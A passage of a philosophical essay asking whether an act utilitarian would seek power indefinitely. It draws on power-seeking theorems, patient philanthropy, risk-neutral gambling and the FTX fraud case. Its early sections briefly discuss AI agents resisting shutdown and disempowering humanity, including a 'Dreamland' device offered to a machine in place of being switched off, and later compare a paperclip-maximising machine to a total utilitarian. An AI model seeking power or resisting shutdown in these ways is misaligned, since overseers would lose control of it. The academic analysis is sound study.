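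The difficulty shrinks as power becomes nearly absolute. Someone with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so she would have every veto and every promotion at once. No expected utility maximiser could prefer any other position, and Tarsney points out that nearly absolute power would be almost as attractive. He concludes that instrumental convergence is a better guide to what agents will do if they have a good chance of near-total control. It is a worse guide in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have strong rivals, and where seeking power is risky and can mean giving up a quiet private life. Ruth would be acting in a world like ours, and the theorems support her premise most firmly for a degree of power that no minister has.

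One agent's power need not reduce another's. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that if anyone suggested a topping, the rest would agree. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. But when people want different things and won't give way, like two candidates for the same ministry, one of them can be sure of getting what she wants only if the others can't stop her.

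### Robbing a bank

Tarsney was responding partly to Gallow and to Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them. Thorstad reports him as arguing that an agent that left humanity powerless might lose options, because it would have fewer other agents to interact with. Gallow also distinguishes a tendency to keep options open from a tendency to make them as secure as possible, and an agent could have the first without the second. He thinks we can't show that agents will seek power in any troubling way without assuming more about what they want.

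In his 2026 paper, Thorstad separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many agents are likely to pursue power.
- Many agents are likely to pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The theorems bear mainly on the first claim. Thorstad uses himself as an example to show why the others don't follow. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He might occasionally compromise on these values, but he wouldn't abandon them for a large sum. Most people are like him. They are glad to be paid, but few would seek great power at serious cost to others, and hardly any want to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly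 because they would expect to fail, but also because most find the prospect unappealing.

He has two objections to counting goals as Turner and colleagues do. Suppose he can either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. If we swap the numbers, we get someone who would rob her. If we added blackmail and murder to his options, most ways of reassigning his values among the outcomes would favour a crime. But we learn almost nothing from this about what he will do, because he could not easily have had those values.

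His other objection concerns counting states. He replaces the state in which a machine is switched off with Dreamland, a large network of states that the machine can move around in but never leave, and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, most reward functions favour going there, so we could make machines safe by offering it to them. Alternatively, a sensible machine would realise that Dreamland's many states are much alike and would give their number little weight. But then the number of states was never a good guide to whether a machine would let its owners switch it off.

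These objections are convincing against arguments that depend on how many goals favour power. They don't affect Tarsney's Proposition 2, which holds for every expected utility maximiser who prefers some outcomes to others, however rare her goals are. Its weakness is that it applies only where an agent who takes the more powerful position can still do everything she could have done without it, which is seldom true of a bank robber or a minister.

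### An agent with one value

Thorstad doesn't discuss act utilitarians, but his bank example suggests that they have fewer reasons than most people to hold back from seeking power. Ruth shares his concern for other people's welfare, and hers is more impartial than most people's. But his other two reasons not to rob the bank, fairness and the rule of law, matter to her only in so far as violating them lowers well-being. She also recognises no side constraints, or limits on how she may treat people that she would refuse to weigh against the good to be gained. Ordinary agents stop short of robbery because they have several values and some scruples. Ruth maximises a single value, so the inference from "power would help" to "she will pursue it" is easier to make about her than about Thorstad.

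A person with scruples can maximise expected utility just as Ruth does, if she assigns a low utility to every outcome in which she has robbed someone. For her, stealing money opens up new options but rules out every outcome in which she has stolen nothing. Ruth differs in that she cares about the theft only for its effects on well-being. If those effects are small, she is in almost the same position as someone who found the money in the street, and Tarsney's propositions come close to describing her choice.

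The inference is weaker for Thorstad's third claim. Bostrom's best-known example of a dangerous machine has the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and gives no weight to human suffering. Because Ruth gives suffering full weight, she would have no reason to take control of everyone's future unless she believed that doing so would make people better off overall, even after counting the misery of those who resisted.

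Ruth's concern for welfare offers limited protection, however, because it doesn't rule out any harm in advance. Thorstad describes "rapid swamping", in which an agent values its goal so highly that the progress it could feasibly make outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity. Something similar can happen to Ruth on a smaller scale whenever she expects the stolen money to do more good than the robbery does harm. If she reasons naively, ignoring lost trust and her own errors, she will agree to some robberies that fail her own standard of rightness.

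## Why the accumulation may never stop: saving and betting

When Ruth left university, she planned to accumulate money and office for twenty years and then start helping people. But none of her six premises sets the limit at twenty years. If one more year of accumulation would let her do more good in the end, then under premise 1 she should continue, and she will face the same choice a year later. Conrad enjoys power, so he never stops seeking it. Ruth could go on just as long without enjoying it, either by letting her fortune grow or by betting it on a chance of a larger one.

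### Saving for later

Suppose Ruth's fund earns 5% a year, while the cost of doing a given amount of good rises by 2% a year. If she waits a year, she will have 1.05 times as much money, and each unit of good will cost 1.02 times as much. The good she can do after n years, compared with giving today, is therefore:

(1.05 ÷ 1.02)ⁿ

Over 100 years the fund grows about 131-fold and costs rise about sevenfold, so Ruth can do 18 times as much good by waiting. Someone saving for her own old age would stop long before then, because she wants to spend the money while she is alive. Ruth counts a benefit equally whenever it occurs, so she considers helping eighteen people in a century better than helping one now.

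Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford, has developed this reasoning as "patient philanthropy". Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), in *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'…*, asked him why investments should grow faster than the cost of helping people. He answered that most people are impatient. Suppose helping someone by a given amount will cost 4% more next year, but people will lend a dollar only if they get back $1.06 then. They must value their well-being next year about 2% less than their well-being now. Their impatience keeps interest rates high, and a donor who doesn't share it can earn that 2% difference every year.

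Trammell tested the argument on a case that favours giving now. He imagined that poverty had disappeared and that the fund could only help ordinary investors in rich countries, who would be 250 times richer than such people are today. At a return of 4.4%, the fund would have grown 165,000-fold after 279 years. He calculated that it would then create more welfare than giving the original sum to the world's poorest people now. This assumes that extra money still does very rich people some good, which he admits is uncertain.

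Saving can also increase a donor's power over other people. If her fund grows two percentage points faster than the world's total wealth, her share of that wealth rises about 52-fold in 200 years. Howie Lempel, one of the interviewers, worried that the most patient group might eventually control much of the world, perhaps to serve narrow values. Trammell agreed that this could happen, but took it as a reason for everyone to think about saving, because people who don't save leave the distant future to those who do. His argument is similar to Ruth's fifth premise, except that the concern is other people's savings instead of a rival candidate.

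### EverBetter wine

The calculation favours waiting in the hundred-and-first year too, and in every year after that. In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock posed a puzzle with the same structure, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013). Most fine wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but a bottle of EverBetter Wine improves for ever. Whatever day we choose to drink it, we would have done better to wait until the next. But if we always wait, we never drink the wine and get nothing from it.

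Ruth is in the same position if her figures never change. Each year she is right that giving next year would do more good than giving now, but if she acts on this every year, she helps nobody. No date is the right one under the definition of act utilitarianism, because a later one would always be better. Giving on any date would be better than waiting forever, but when the date she picks arrives, she will have the same reason to postpone.

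Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, states exactly when this problem arises. His result is about a household that spends a fixed budget over an endless future, but the same mathematics applies to a donor who is the only funder of a cause. Let r be the yearly return on the fund, and δ the yearly rate at which the spender discounts later benefits. A third number, γ, measures how quickly extra spending loses its value. If she doubles what she spends in a year, the next dollar does 1/2^γ times as much good as before. A best spending plan exists only if:

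δ > r(1 − γ)

Because Ruth does not discount later benefits, her δ is 0, and the condition holds only if γ is greater than 1, meaning that doubling her spending would cut the value of the next dollar by more than half. If its value falls more slowly, she can improve any plan by postponing some of the spending. With γ = 2 and a return of 2.9% after allowing for rising costs, the best plan is to spend about 1.45% of the fund each year, starting immediately, which would still let the fund grow.

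Many donors who think about these questions set δ at zero. Trammell cites a survey of people in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Of the 377 who answered a question about discounting, 44% reported a rate of zero.

His paper gives a patient donor another reason to wait. If less patient donors are already paying for today's clinics, an extra dollar will do more good after they have spent their money. In the simplest versions of his model, the patient donor spends nothing in the early years. If she provides only a tiny share of a cause's funds, a law that forces her to pay out a minimum each year can be almost as bad, by her own standards, as confiscating everything.

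### What would make her stop

Ruth might lose the fund to war, theft or a bad investment, or her successors might use it for something else. In the example, waiting a year is worthwhile only if the chance of such a loss that year is less than 1 − 1.02/1.05, or about 2.9%. If the risk is 2% a year, waiting a century still multiplies the expected good by 2.4, although the fund has only a 13% chance of lasting that long. If it is 3%, waiting a century lowers the expected good by about 14%.

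However, a constant risk does not give her a date on which to stop waiting. If the risk is below 2.9%, she has reason to wait forever, and if it is above 2.9%, she should give at once. Waiting a while and then giving makes sense only if something changes as the fund gets older or larger. Trammell suggests that a larger fund might attract more people who want to seize it, though it could also pay for better legal protection. He also expects interest rates to fall as patient savers acquire more of the world's assets, which would end the advantage of waiting, but perhaps only when those savers owned nearly everything.

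Real attempts to save for centuries have had mixed results. Benjamin Franklin left money for Boston and Philadelphia to invest for a few hundred years. As Trammell recalls it, Philadelphia spent its share after about a century, while Boston put its share into bonds that paid little. Foundations and religious bodies have lasted better than family trusts. But American foundations must pay out at least 5% of their assets a year, which would use up the whole return in Ruth's example.

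Political influence is harder to save than money. Suppose Ruth has a 10% chance each year of losing her ministry, through an election or a quarrel with the prime minister. If doing the same amount of good takes 2% more influence each year, her influence has to grow by more than 13% a year to make waiting worthwhile. A young politician's influence might grow that fast, but a minister's could do so for only a few years. The argument for waiting indefinitely is therefore much stronger for Ruth's fortune than for her political career.

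Another reason to stop is that giving may do more good now than later. Some poor countries are growing quickly, so the cost of helping people there may rise by more than 5% a year. Trammell doubts that this is true in general, since the estimated cost of saving a life through charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell had recently fallen from about $3,400 to about $2,000. He adds that poor countries can't catch up for ever, so their growth could make giving now better than giving in a few years without making it better than giving in a few centuries. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* also defends waiting, but leaves open whether the argument covers attempts to prevent human extinction, because nobody has a simple model of how the cost of reducing that risk changes over time.

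A patient donor can also wait for a rare moment when money has lasting effects. Trammell's example is a convention to write a world constitution after a third world war. But a donor can always imagine a more important moment than the present one. When COVID-19 spread in early 2020, Trammell thought patient donors should probably keep waiting, because most of the damage would pass within a few years and governments were already willing to spend on it. His reasons were sensible, but a donor whose standard rules out even that pandemic could wait a very long time.

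Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, points out that poor people who receive money today could invest it themselves and earn the same return. According to Trammell, most would spend it sooner because they are impatient. Ruth would have to explain why she should overrule their choice of when to benefit. She could answer that she is also acting for people who haven't been born yet, but this doesn't help her if she is only postponing a gift to the same people.

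### Double or nothing

An agent can also keep accumulating by gambling. Most people should avoid large gambles with their own money, because each extra dollar does them less good than the one before. The first million buys a house and a secure old age, while the tenth changes little. Someone with $10 million would be foolish to stake it all on an even chance of $20 million. But if Ruth spends her money on vaccines, her tenth million may save about as many lives as her first.

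Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX who was later convicted of fraud, made this argument in a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours. He said that doing good has no diminishing returns, because "more good is more good". Good uses for money might eventually run out, but he guessed that this would take at least $100 billion. His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, agreed that staking $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion would be madness for an individual but "not so crazy" for an altruist. After FTX collapsed, 80,000 Hours stopped presenting Bankman-Fried as a good example.

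Bankman-Fried said he had reasoned this way when he started FTX. He already owned a successful trading firm but saw "no reason to stop at just doing well". He gave the new exchange a 20% chance of succeeding, which made him the most optimistic person in the company. He went ahead because the possible profits were so large that a fifth of them was still a great deal of money.

His approach is risk neutral, meaning that it ranks gambles by expected value alone and gives no extra weight to avoiding ruin. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether a follower of Bentham should be risk neutral about social welfare, and he said yes, very strongly. Cowen then asked whether he would play, and keep playing, a game with a 51% chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears.

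If we count the present Earth as 1, the expected value after one round is 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02. Each round therefore raises the expected value by 2% but cuts the chance of having anything left by 49%.

| Rounds | Chance of having anything left | What is left after winning every round | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
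| 20 | 0.00014% | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

A player who never stops will eventually lose everything, on average in about the second round. The problem is the same as with the wine. Twenty rounds have a higher expected value than ten, and thirty have a higher one than twenty, but playing forever is worth nothing. However, someone who keeps postponing her gift still has the money and can change her mind, while the gambler has probably lost everything before she considers stopping.

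Bankman-Fried first pointed out that two Earths in the same universe might not be worth twice as much as one, since people from the first might have settled the second anyway. Cowen told him to set this aside and asked whether repeated play wouldn't just "St. Petersburg paradox you into nonexistence". The St. Petersburg paradox is an old puzzle about a coin game whose expected value is infinite, although hardly anyone would pay much to play it. Bankman-Fried replied that repeated play might lead to "an enormously valuable existence", but he never plainly said that he would play.

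### The Kelly rule

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published an alternative to staking everything that is now well known among gamblers and investors. For a bet that pays even money, the Kelly rule is to stake a share of one's wealth equal to the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. At Cowen's odds the share is 0.51 − 0.49, or 2%.

A gambler who follows the rule can't lose everything, because she always keeps 98% of what she has. Her wealth typically grows by only about 0.02% a round, but after enough bets she will almost certainly be richer than someone who always stakes a different share. If she staked more than about 4% each time, her wealth would tend to shrink in the long run, even though each bet was in her favour.

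The Kelly rule is the best policy for someone who values each doubling of her wealth equally, whether she starts with a thousand dollars or a billion. It does not suit a risk-neutral agent, who values each extra dollar equally. Staking 2% of her wealth raises its expected value by only 0.04% a round, compared with 2% if she stakes everything. She can accept that the Kelly gambler will almost certainly finish richer, because her gains in the rare case where she wins every round outweigh her losses in all the others.

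### Whether to be risk neutral

Risk neutrality is easiest to defend when many people face separate gambles. Suppose a million people can each either save one life for certain or take a 51% chance of saving two. If they all play safe, they save a million lives. If they all gamble, and their chances are independent, they save about 1,020,000 and almost certainly no fewer than a million. Someone who cares equally about everyone seems to have no reason to insist that their own gamble succeed.

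Cowen's game has no such averaging, because the player stakes everything won so far on each round. To recommend playing, a risk-neutral agent has to believe that a tiny chance of an enormous good can outweigh the near certainty of losing everything, even if she can try only once, and the example of the million lives doesn't show that it can.

Diminishing returns give a real donor a stopping point. If any money above Bankman-Fried's $100 billion were useless, a donor with $10 billion who could bet at Cowen's odds should stake everything at $10 billion, $20 billion and $40 billion, because he could use all the winnings. He should stop at $80 billion, because a 51% chance of $100 billion in useful money is worth only $51 billion. But he has an 87% chance of being ruined before he gets there. In practice the best opportunities run out gradually, so a donor should become cautious sooner.

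This reply does not apply to Cowen's original game, because he stipulated that the value itself doubles. The reply also depends on how much other donors have. Suppose a hundred donors give equally to one cause, and each doubling of its total funds does the same amount of good. If the other ninety-nine keep their money safe, the hundredth can bet her whole fortune at Cowen's odds, because it is only 1% of the cause's money and the Kelly rule allows 2%. If all hundred bet their fortunes on separate coins, the cause will rarely lose more than a fifth of its funds. But if they all bet on the same coin, the cause has a 49% chance of losing everything.

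Donors' fortunes often rise and fall together, since many own similar shares. Trammell argued in *Against much financial risk tolerance* that an altruist therefore can't justify unusual risks just by pointing out that she provides a small part of the total. A critic replied in the discussion of that piece that donors can always find more people to help, so the value of extra money falls more slowly for them than for someone spending on herself. The critic added that natural disasters in poor countries have little to do with share prices in rich ones. These are good reasons for a donor to take more risk than a family saving for retirement, but they don't justify staking everything.

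Ruth also has to estimate her chances of winning an election or building a company, whereas Cowen simply stated the 51%. If her true chance is 49%, each round lowers expected value by 2%, and few people can forecast their own success accurately enough to tell 49% from 51%.

If Ruth accepts Cowen's figures and still refuses to play, she has to reject expected value as her guide. She can still be an act utilitarian, since expected value is only the theory's working rule for uncertain choices. Bankman-Fried conceded that expected values become very hard to handle once infinite happiness is possible. But Ruth would have to change her first premise, and the new version would have drawbacks. If she gives extra weight to avoiding the worst outcomes, she may sometimes choose a safer plan that saves fewer lives on average.

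She could instead ignore any outcome with a probability below one in a million. That would stop her from planning to play twenty-one rounds, because her chance of winning them all is below this limit. But the limit works only if she applies it to the whole plan before she starts. If she decides one round at a time, it never takes effect, because her chance of winning the next round is always 51%.

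## Why observers cannot easily tell it from love of power: the case of FTX

In the twenty years her colleagues have watched her, Ruth has taken every promotion, kept nearly all her money, and told anyone who asked that she means to relieve suffering. Conrad has done the same, but he talks about relieving suffering because voters would be put off if he admitted that he likes being obeyed. Their colleagues have very little evidence to tell them which of the two loves power for its own sake.

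### What an accepted promotion shows

Bayes' rule tells us how far a piece of evidence should change an opinion. Let L stand for "she loves power for its own sake" and A for "she accepts a more powerful post". Once we have seen A, the probability of L is:

P(L | A) = P(A | L) × P(L) ÷ [P(A | L) × P(L) + P(A | not L) × P(not L)]

Suppose a colleague initially thinks there is a 10% chance that Ruth loves power. Someone who loves power would accept the post with probability 0.99. An altruist with Ruth's plan would accept with probability 0.95, because the post would help her do more good. (All the figures in this example are invented.) When Ruth accepts, the colleague's estimate rises only to 0.099 ÷ (0.099 + 0.855), or about 10.4%. If he sees her accept ten promotions and treats each as separate evidence, his estimate still rises only to about 14%.

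The colleague would learn more from an action that altruists and people who love power take at very different rates. Suppose a successor is clearly better placed to do good with Ruth's ministry, and Ruth refuses to hand it over. Someone who loves power would refuse 95% of the time, and an altruist 20% of the time. The colleague's estimate that Ruth loves power now rises from 10% to 0.095 ÷ (0.095 + 0.18), or about 35%. If she hands the ministry over, he learns even more. Only 5% of people who love power would do that, compared with 80% of altruists, so his estimate falls from 10% to 0.7%.

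The answer also depends on what the observer believed beforehand. A colleague who already thought there was a 50% chance that Ruth loved power would move to 83% after the same refusal, while one who started at 1% would end below 5%. They could agree about everything Ruth had done, both reason correctly, and still hold very different opinions of her.

The right starting figure isn't obvious. People who love power try harder for office than most, so they are probably more common among ministers than among graduates. If love of power makes someone three times as likely to become a minister, and 10% of graduates have it, then 25% of ministers will have it. But altruists with Ruth's plan also try harder than most, so they too will be more common among ministers.

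### Tests that could separate them

Ruth wants money and office only for what she can do with them, so she should sometimes act differently from Conrad. She should spend when her best opportunity comes, accept checks on her judgment, and step aside for someone who would do better.

An observer who waits to see whether Ruth spends may wait for decades, since nobody can be sure that an opportunity was the best one until the later ones have passed. Conrad can also fake this test by giving 2% of his fortune to a children's hospital, which gains him power at little cost if it doubles his popularity. Observers could look instead for gifts that bring the giver no advantage, such as anonymous donations to people who can't vote. But Ruth also has a reason to avoid those gifts, since a public donation to the same cause would help her career as well.

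Ruth could accept checks on her power much sooner. In her first year, she could appoint independent auditors or give a board the authority to dismiss her. If she is unsure whether she will use power well, she should want these checks. But a naive act utilitarian may see a board mainly as a group of less far-sighted people who could stop her from doing good, and she would then resist it as firmly as Conrad would. So a minister who refuses checks is probably not a prudent utilitarian, but observers still can't tell whether she is a naive one or loves power. Conrad can also easily fake acceptance by filling the board with friends and showing the auditors only some of the accounts. Observers learn most when a board first forbids something the minister badly wants, and that may not happen for years.

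On the figures above, giving up power is the most informative of these tests, but it usually comes last, after most of the good or harm is done. People who love power can also fake it. Suppose half of them would give up a title if they could go on directing whoever held it next. A handover would then lower the colleague's estimate only from 10% to about 6.5%. A refusal can mislead him in the other direction, because Ruth may sincerely think she is the better minister even when he thinks the successor is better placed. If altruists overrate themselves enough to refuse 70% of the time, her refusal raises his estimate only to 13%.

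### Paperclips and pleasure

Even an observer who could read Ruth's mind and confirm that she cared only about well-being might not be reassured. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that the imagined paperclip machine looks much like a total utilitarian, someone who wants the largest possible sum of well-being. Each has one aim, and with enough power would fill the universe with whatever arrangement of matter best served that aim. For the utilitarian this might be "hedonium", matter arranged to produce pleasure as efficiently as possible. Human bodies are inefficient at producing either paperclips or pleasure, so in theory both would replace us.

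The two agents still differ morally, because only the utilitarian would count our deaths as a loss. But the people about to die would have little reason to care about this difference, and before then they would have seen both agents gathering resources in much the same way.

Carlsmith thinks decent people differ from the paperclip machine partly because they have what he calls niceness, which includes giving some weight to other people's preferences just because they have them. He imagines a sect whose members spend their spare money on making paperclips. They obey the law, are kind to their neighbours, and keep neat stacks of boxes in their back yards. Their goal is as pointless as the machine's, but hardly anyone would fear them, because they don't take what belongs to other people.

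Observers could use this idea without knowing anyone's final goal, by asking how Ruth treats people who want something different and whether she leaves them alone when she could override them. But people with little power have selfish reasons to respect others. A paperclip machine that could easily be switched off would probably obey the law too. Carlsmith's comparison also concerns agents with enormous power, and a minister cannot replace her voters with hedonium, although she can spend their money.

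### What happened at FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried is the best-known person to have given reasons like Ruth's for getting rich. He said he was earning to give, and he argued in interviews for large, risk-neutral bets. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Sam Bankman-Fried’s 25-year sentence shows crypto schemers can't hide*, he became known for his commitment to effective altruism, and *Forbes* estimated his fortune at $26 billion before he turned 30.

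Bankman-Fried controlled two companies. Alameda Research, which he founded in 2017, traded cryptocurrencies. FTX, which followed in 2019, was an exchange where customers deposited money to buy and sell them. By 2022, customers were trading $10 billion to $15 billion a day. *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (Parker, 2026), the federal appeals court's ruling in his case, describes what happened next. Because a jury had already convicted him, Parker viewed the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution.

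Alameda was FTX's largest customer and its main market maker, standing ready to buy and sell so that other customers could trade easily. FTX gave it a large line of credit for this purpose. Gary Wang, who co-founded FTX and wrote software for it, testified that he and Bankman-Fried had also built secret privileges into the exchange's code that let Alameda withdraw money up to a credit limit of $65 billion. Some of the money that customers thought they were depositing with FTX went straight into Alameda's bank account. Meanwhile, Bankman-Fried was telling the public that FTX kept customers' money safe and did not invest it.

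Cryptocurrency prices collapsed in 2022. Alameda's assets had exceeded its debts by more than $40 billion in late 2021, but by June 2022 the difference was about $10 billion, and lenders were asking for their money back. Caroline Ellison, who was running Alameda, testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay them with FTX customers' money. She also said he had her send a lender a false balance sheet. According to Godoy and Cohen's Reuters report from the trial, *Sam Bankman-Fried played by his own rules, Caroline Ellison testifies*, the false figures hid about $10 billion that Alameda had borrowed from FTX's customers. Other customer money went into investments, political donations and property.

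On 2 November 2022, a cryptocurrency news site published a version of Alameda's balance sheet. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and Bankman-Fried posted on Twitter that FTX and its assets were fine. FTX could not pay everyone and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The judge who later sentenced him put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders.

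After a four-week trial in 2023, a jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts. Two were for wire fraud, which is fraud committed by electronic communication, and two were for conspiring to commit it. The other three were for conspiring to commit securities fraud, commodities fraud and money laundering. On 28 March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11.02 billion. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fallen crypto mogul Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years in prison* reports that prosecutors had asked for 40 to 50 years and the defence for fewer than ten.

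Bankman-Fried appealed, arguing among other things that Kaplan should have let him show that his companies had enough assets to repay everyone eventually. On 12 June 2026 the appeals court rejected all his arguments. Parker relied partly on a 2025 Supreme Court decision that someone can commit fraud without intending to leave the victim poorer. FTX's customers were victims as soon as Bankman-Fried moved their money to Alameda, even if he sincerely expected to return it.

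He has also asked President Trump for a pardon, although Trump had said in January 2026 that he would not grant him one. *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Trump for a pardon* (Delouya, 2026) explains that Bankman-Fried applied for a "pardon after completion of sentence", which would restore rights such as voting once he had served his term but would not erase the conviction. On 10 September 2026 he asked the Supreme Court to review the case, claiming in his petition that customers "now have been repaid, with substantial interest" (Varona, 2026, *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*). According to The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026), the justices are expected to decide later this year whether to take the case.

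### Rival accounts of his motives

Ellison gave the jury an explanation that sounds like Ruth's argument. She testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and thought the only moral rule was to do the greatest good for the greatest number. She said he didn't think rules against lying and stealing fit into this. Weiss (2023) adds in *Caroline Ellison’s latest testimony included utilitarianism, Saudi money, Thai prostitutes* that his views gradually influenced hers. If Ellison is right, he was a naive act utilitarian who took customers' money because he expected to do more good with it.

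However, she had pleaded guilty to fraud and was cooperating with the prosecution in the hope of a lighter sentence. Her testimony also made her look less responsible, since it explained how a man with unusual beliefs had led her astray. The defence urged jurors to ask whether she and the other cooperating witnesses were now putting a sinister interpretation on decisions they had supported at the time.

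Other evidence supports parts of Ellison's account. Parker cites a former Alameda engineer who described a secretly recorded meeting where Ellison told her staff that Bankman-Fried had decided to repay Alameda's loans with customers' money. She said this before she had any agreement with prosecutors, though she already had a reason to shift the blame. Bankman-Fried's own interviews are also evidence of his utilitarian beliefs, but they don't confirm that he saw no place for rules against lying and stealing. We depend largely on Ellison for that claim, and she was remembering private conversations with a former boyfriend.

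Kaplan rejected the idea that Bankman-Fried had acted out of altruism. He said at the sentencing that Bankman-Fried had wanted to be a "hugely, hugely politically influential person" (CNN, 2024). There was plenty of evidence for this. Bankman-Fried had spent over $93 million on political donations (Rowe, 2024, *Even in his final hour, Sam Bankman-Fried insisted FTX was a crisis*), and Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried gave himself a 5% chance of becoming president of the United States. Another FTX executive, Nishad Singh, testified that he had signed blank cheques to conceal that some donations came from customers' money.

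This shows that he wanted influence, but Ruth wants it too. A utilitarian who believed that governments could prevent pandemics or relieve poverty would have good reason to court politicians, and might even hope to become president. Kaplan had to decide how dangerous Bankman-Fried was and how long to imprison him, and he could do both without working out whether Bankman-Fried wanted influence as a means or for its own sake.

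Kaplan also described him as a "math nerd" who judged decisions by their expected value, and said that he had weighed the risk of getting caught against the chance of large gains. Bankman-Fried's lawyer, Marc Mukasey, had similarly told the court in his defence that his client "makes decisions with math in his head" and without malice. Both men may have been right about how he made decisions. But a person can calculate expected money or influence as easily as expected well-being, so we can't infer from either remark what he was trying to maximise.

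Bankman-Fried seemed to disown some of his moral talk. A few days after the bankruptcy, he exchanged messages with the journalist Kelsey Piper, who published them in *Vox*. She asked whether his talk about ethics had been mostly a front. He said yes, then added that this was a lot of it but not all. On a simple reading, he wanted to win and had used altruism to make himself popular.

Ellison's testimony gives this reading some support. She said that Bankman-Fried cultivated the image of an eccentric founder and considered his untidy hair "very valuable". If he managed his hair for its value, he may well have managed his principles the same way. But a sincere altruist who needed investors would also have had reason to cultivate an image and to exaggerate his respect for ordinary rules. It is unclear from the message which of his statements he was taking back. He may have been taking back his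 professed concern for strangers, or only his assurances that he would never do anything unethical to help them. He also wrote the message days after losing nearly everything, to someone who was challenging him, and people in that position don't always describe themselves accurately.

At his trial, Bankman-Fried gave a different account, denying that he had defrauded anyone or taken customers' money. He said he had been surprised to learn in October 2022 that Alameda owed FTX $8 billion, but had thought it could pay because its assets still exceeded its debts by $10 billion. He said his biggest mistake was running FTX without a risk management team. If this were true, his ethics would be irrelevant, because he would have been careless with money he never meant to steal. The jury did not believe him, and Judge Kaplan said that he had repeatedly lied under oath.

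### What the record settles

The trial established that Bankman-Fried deliberately deceived people to get control of their money. The jurors did not have to decide what he ultimately wanted the money for, whether to cure malaria or to become president. Judge Kaplan had instructed them that if Bankman-Fried meant to deprive his victims of their money, even temporarily, honestly believing that the victims would benefit in the end did not excuse his lies.

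Most of what he did also has an explanation on either view of his motives:

| What he did | If he wanted power in order to do good | If he wanted power for its own sake |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid Alameda's lenders with customers' money | The companies' collapse would have ended his giving | The companies' collapse would have ended his influence |
| Gave large sums to politicians | Governments can do more good than any donor | Politicians would listen to him |
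| Lied about the safety of deposits | The truth would have caused a run on FTX | The truth would have caused a run on FTX |
| Kept control of Alameda after giving up its top job | He trusted his own judgment most | He didn't want anyone else in charge |
| Bought luxury property | Hard to explain, except perhaps as a way to attract staff | A sign of status, or simply a comfortable place to live |

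The property is the strongest evidence against pure altruism. According to Parker, Bankman-Fried used FTX as "his own personal piggy bank". But someone may buy a beautiful house just to enjoy it, so the property is better evidence of selfishness than of love of power. He may also have meant to give most of the money away. Plenty of sincere donors live well, and a man with $26 billion could spend a great deal on himself and still have nearly all of it left to give.

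The fraud is better evidence of how Bankman-Fried reasoned than of his final aim. Suppose that, of all founders who say they are earning to give, 80% are prudent utilitarians, 10% are naive ones and 10% love power, and that 1% of the prudent ones would commit a large fraud if they had the chance, compared with 20% of each of the other groups. If a founder commits such a fraud, the probability that he loves power rises from 10% to about 42%, as does the probability that he is a naive utilitarian. The probability that he is a prudent one falls from 80% to about 17%. These figures are invented, and someone who thinks lovers of power are more tempted by fraud than naive utilitarians are will get a different result. But without a reason to think so, an observer cannot use the fraud to tell the two apart.

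The tests described earlier don't distinguish between the two explanations either. FTX collapsed before anyone could see whether Bankman-Fried would give away most of his fortune. He escaped effective checks on how he used customers' money, but a naive utilitarian who trusted his own estimates might have done the same. He gave up the top job at Alameda in 2021, which could have looked like a willingness to share power. Yet Ellison testified that he was still giving her orders in 2022, and Parker notes that neither side disputed that he controlled both companies.

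His conduct since then is just as ambiguous. He was once among the largest donors to Democratic campaigns, but Delouya reports that from prison he has posted messages supporting the Trump administration. He might be seeking a pardon for purely selfish reasons, or because he thinks he could still do a great deal of good if he were free. At his sentencing he said, "My useful life is probably over." He could have been expressing an altruist's regret that he could no longer help people, or regret at losing a powerful position.

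These explanations would be easier to tell apart if he had knowingly faced a clear choice between keeping power and doing more good without it, but nothing that came out at the trial shows him making such a choice. He may also have had several motives at once and deceived himself about which mattered most, so even a sincere answer from him would not be conclusive.

Someone who will lie and gamble with other people's savings is dangerous whether he does it to help strangers or himself. The people who lost money could tell they had been wrong to trust Bankman-Fried without knowing which he had intended, and Judge Kaplan could sentence him without knowing either. Kaplan said there was a risk that Bankman-Fried would "be in position to do something very bad in the future", and that the prison term was meant partly to prevent this.

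Motives can also change over time, which makes them harder for observers to identify. Ellison testified that when she started at Alameda, she would not have believed that in a few years she would be sending lenders false balance sheets and taking customers' money. She said she had become "more willing to do things like lie and steal". If Bankman-Fried changed as much as she did, his reasons for fighting to save Alameda in 2022 may have differed from his reasons for founding it in 2017.

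## How power wanted as a means becomes wanted for itself

If Ellison described herself honestly, a few years in a powerful job changed what she was willing to do. Ruth might change more deeply. She wanted office at twenty-two only to relieve suffering, but by forty-five she may want it for its own sake, as Conrad does, without having decided to and perhaps without having noticed.

### Habit

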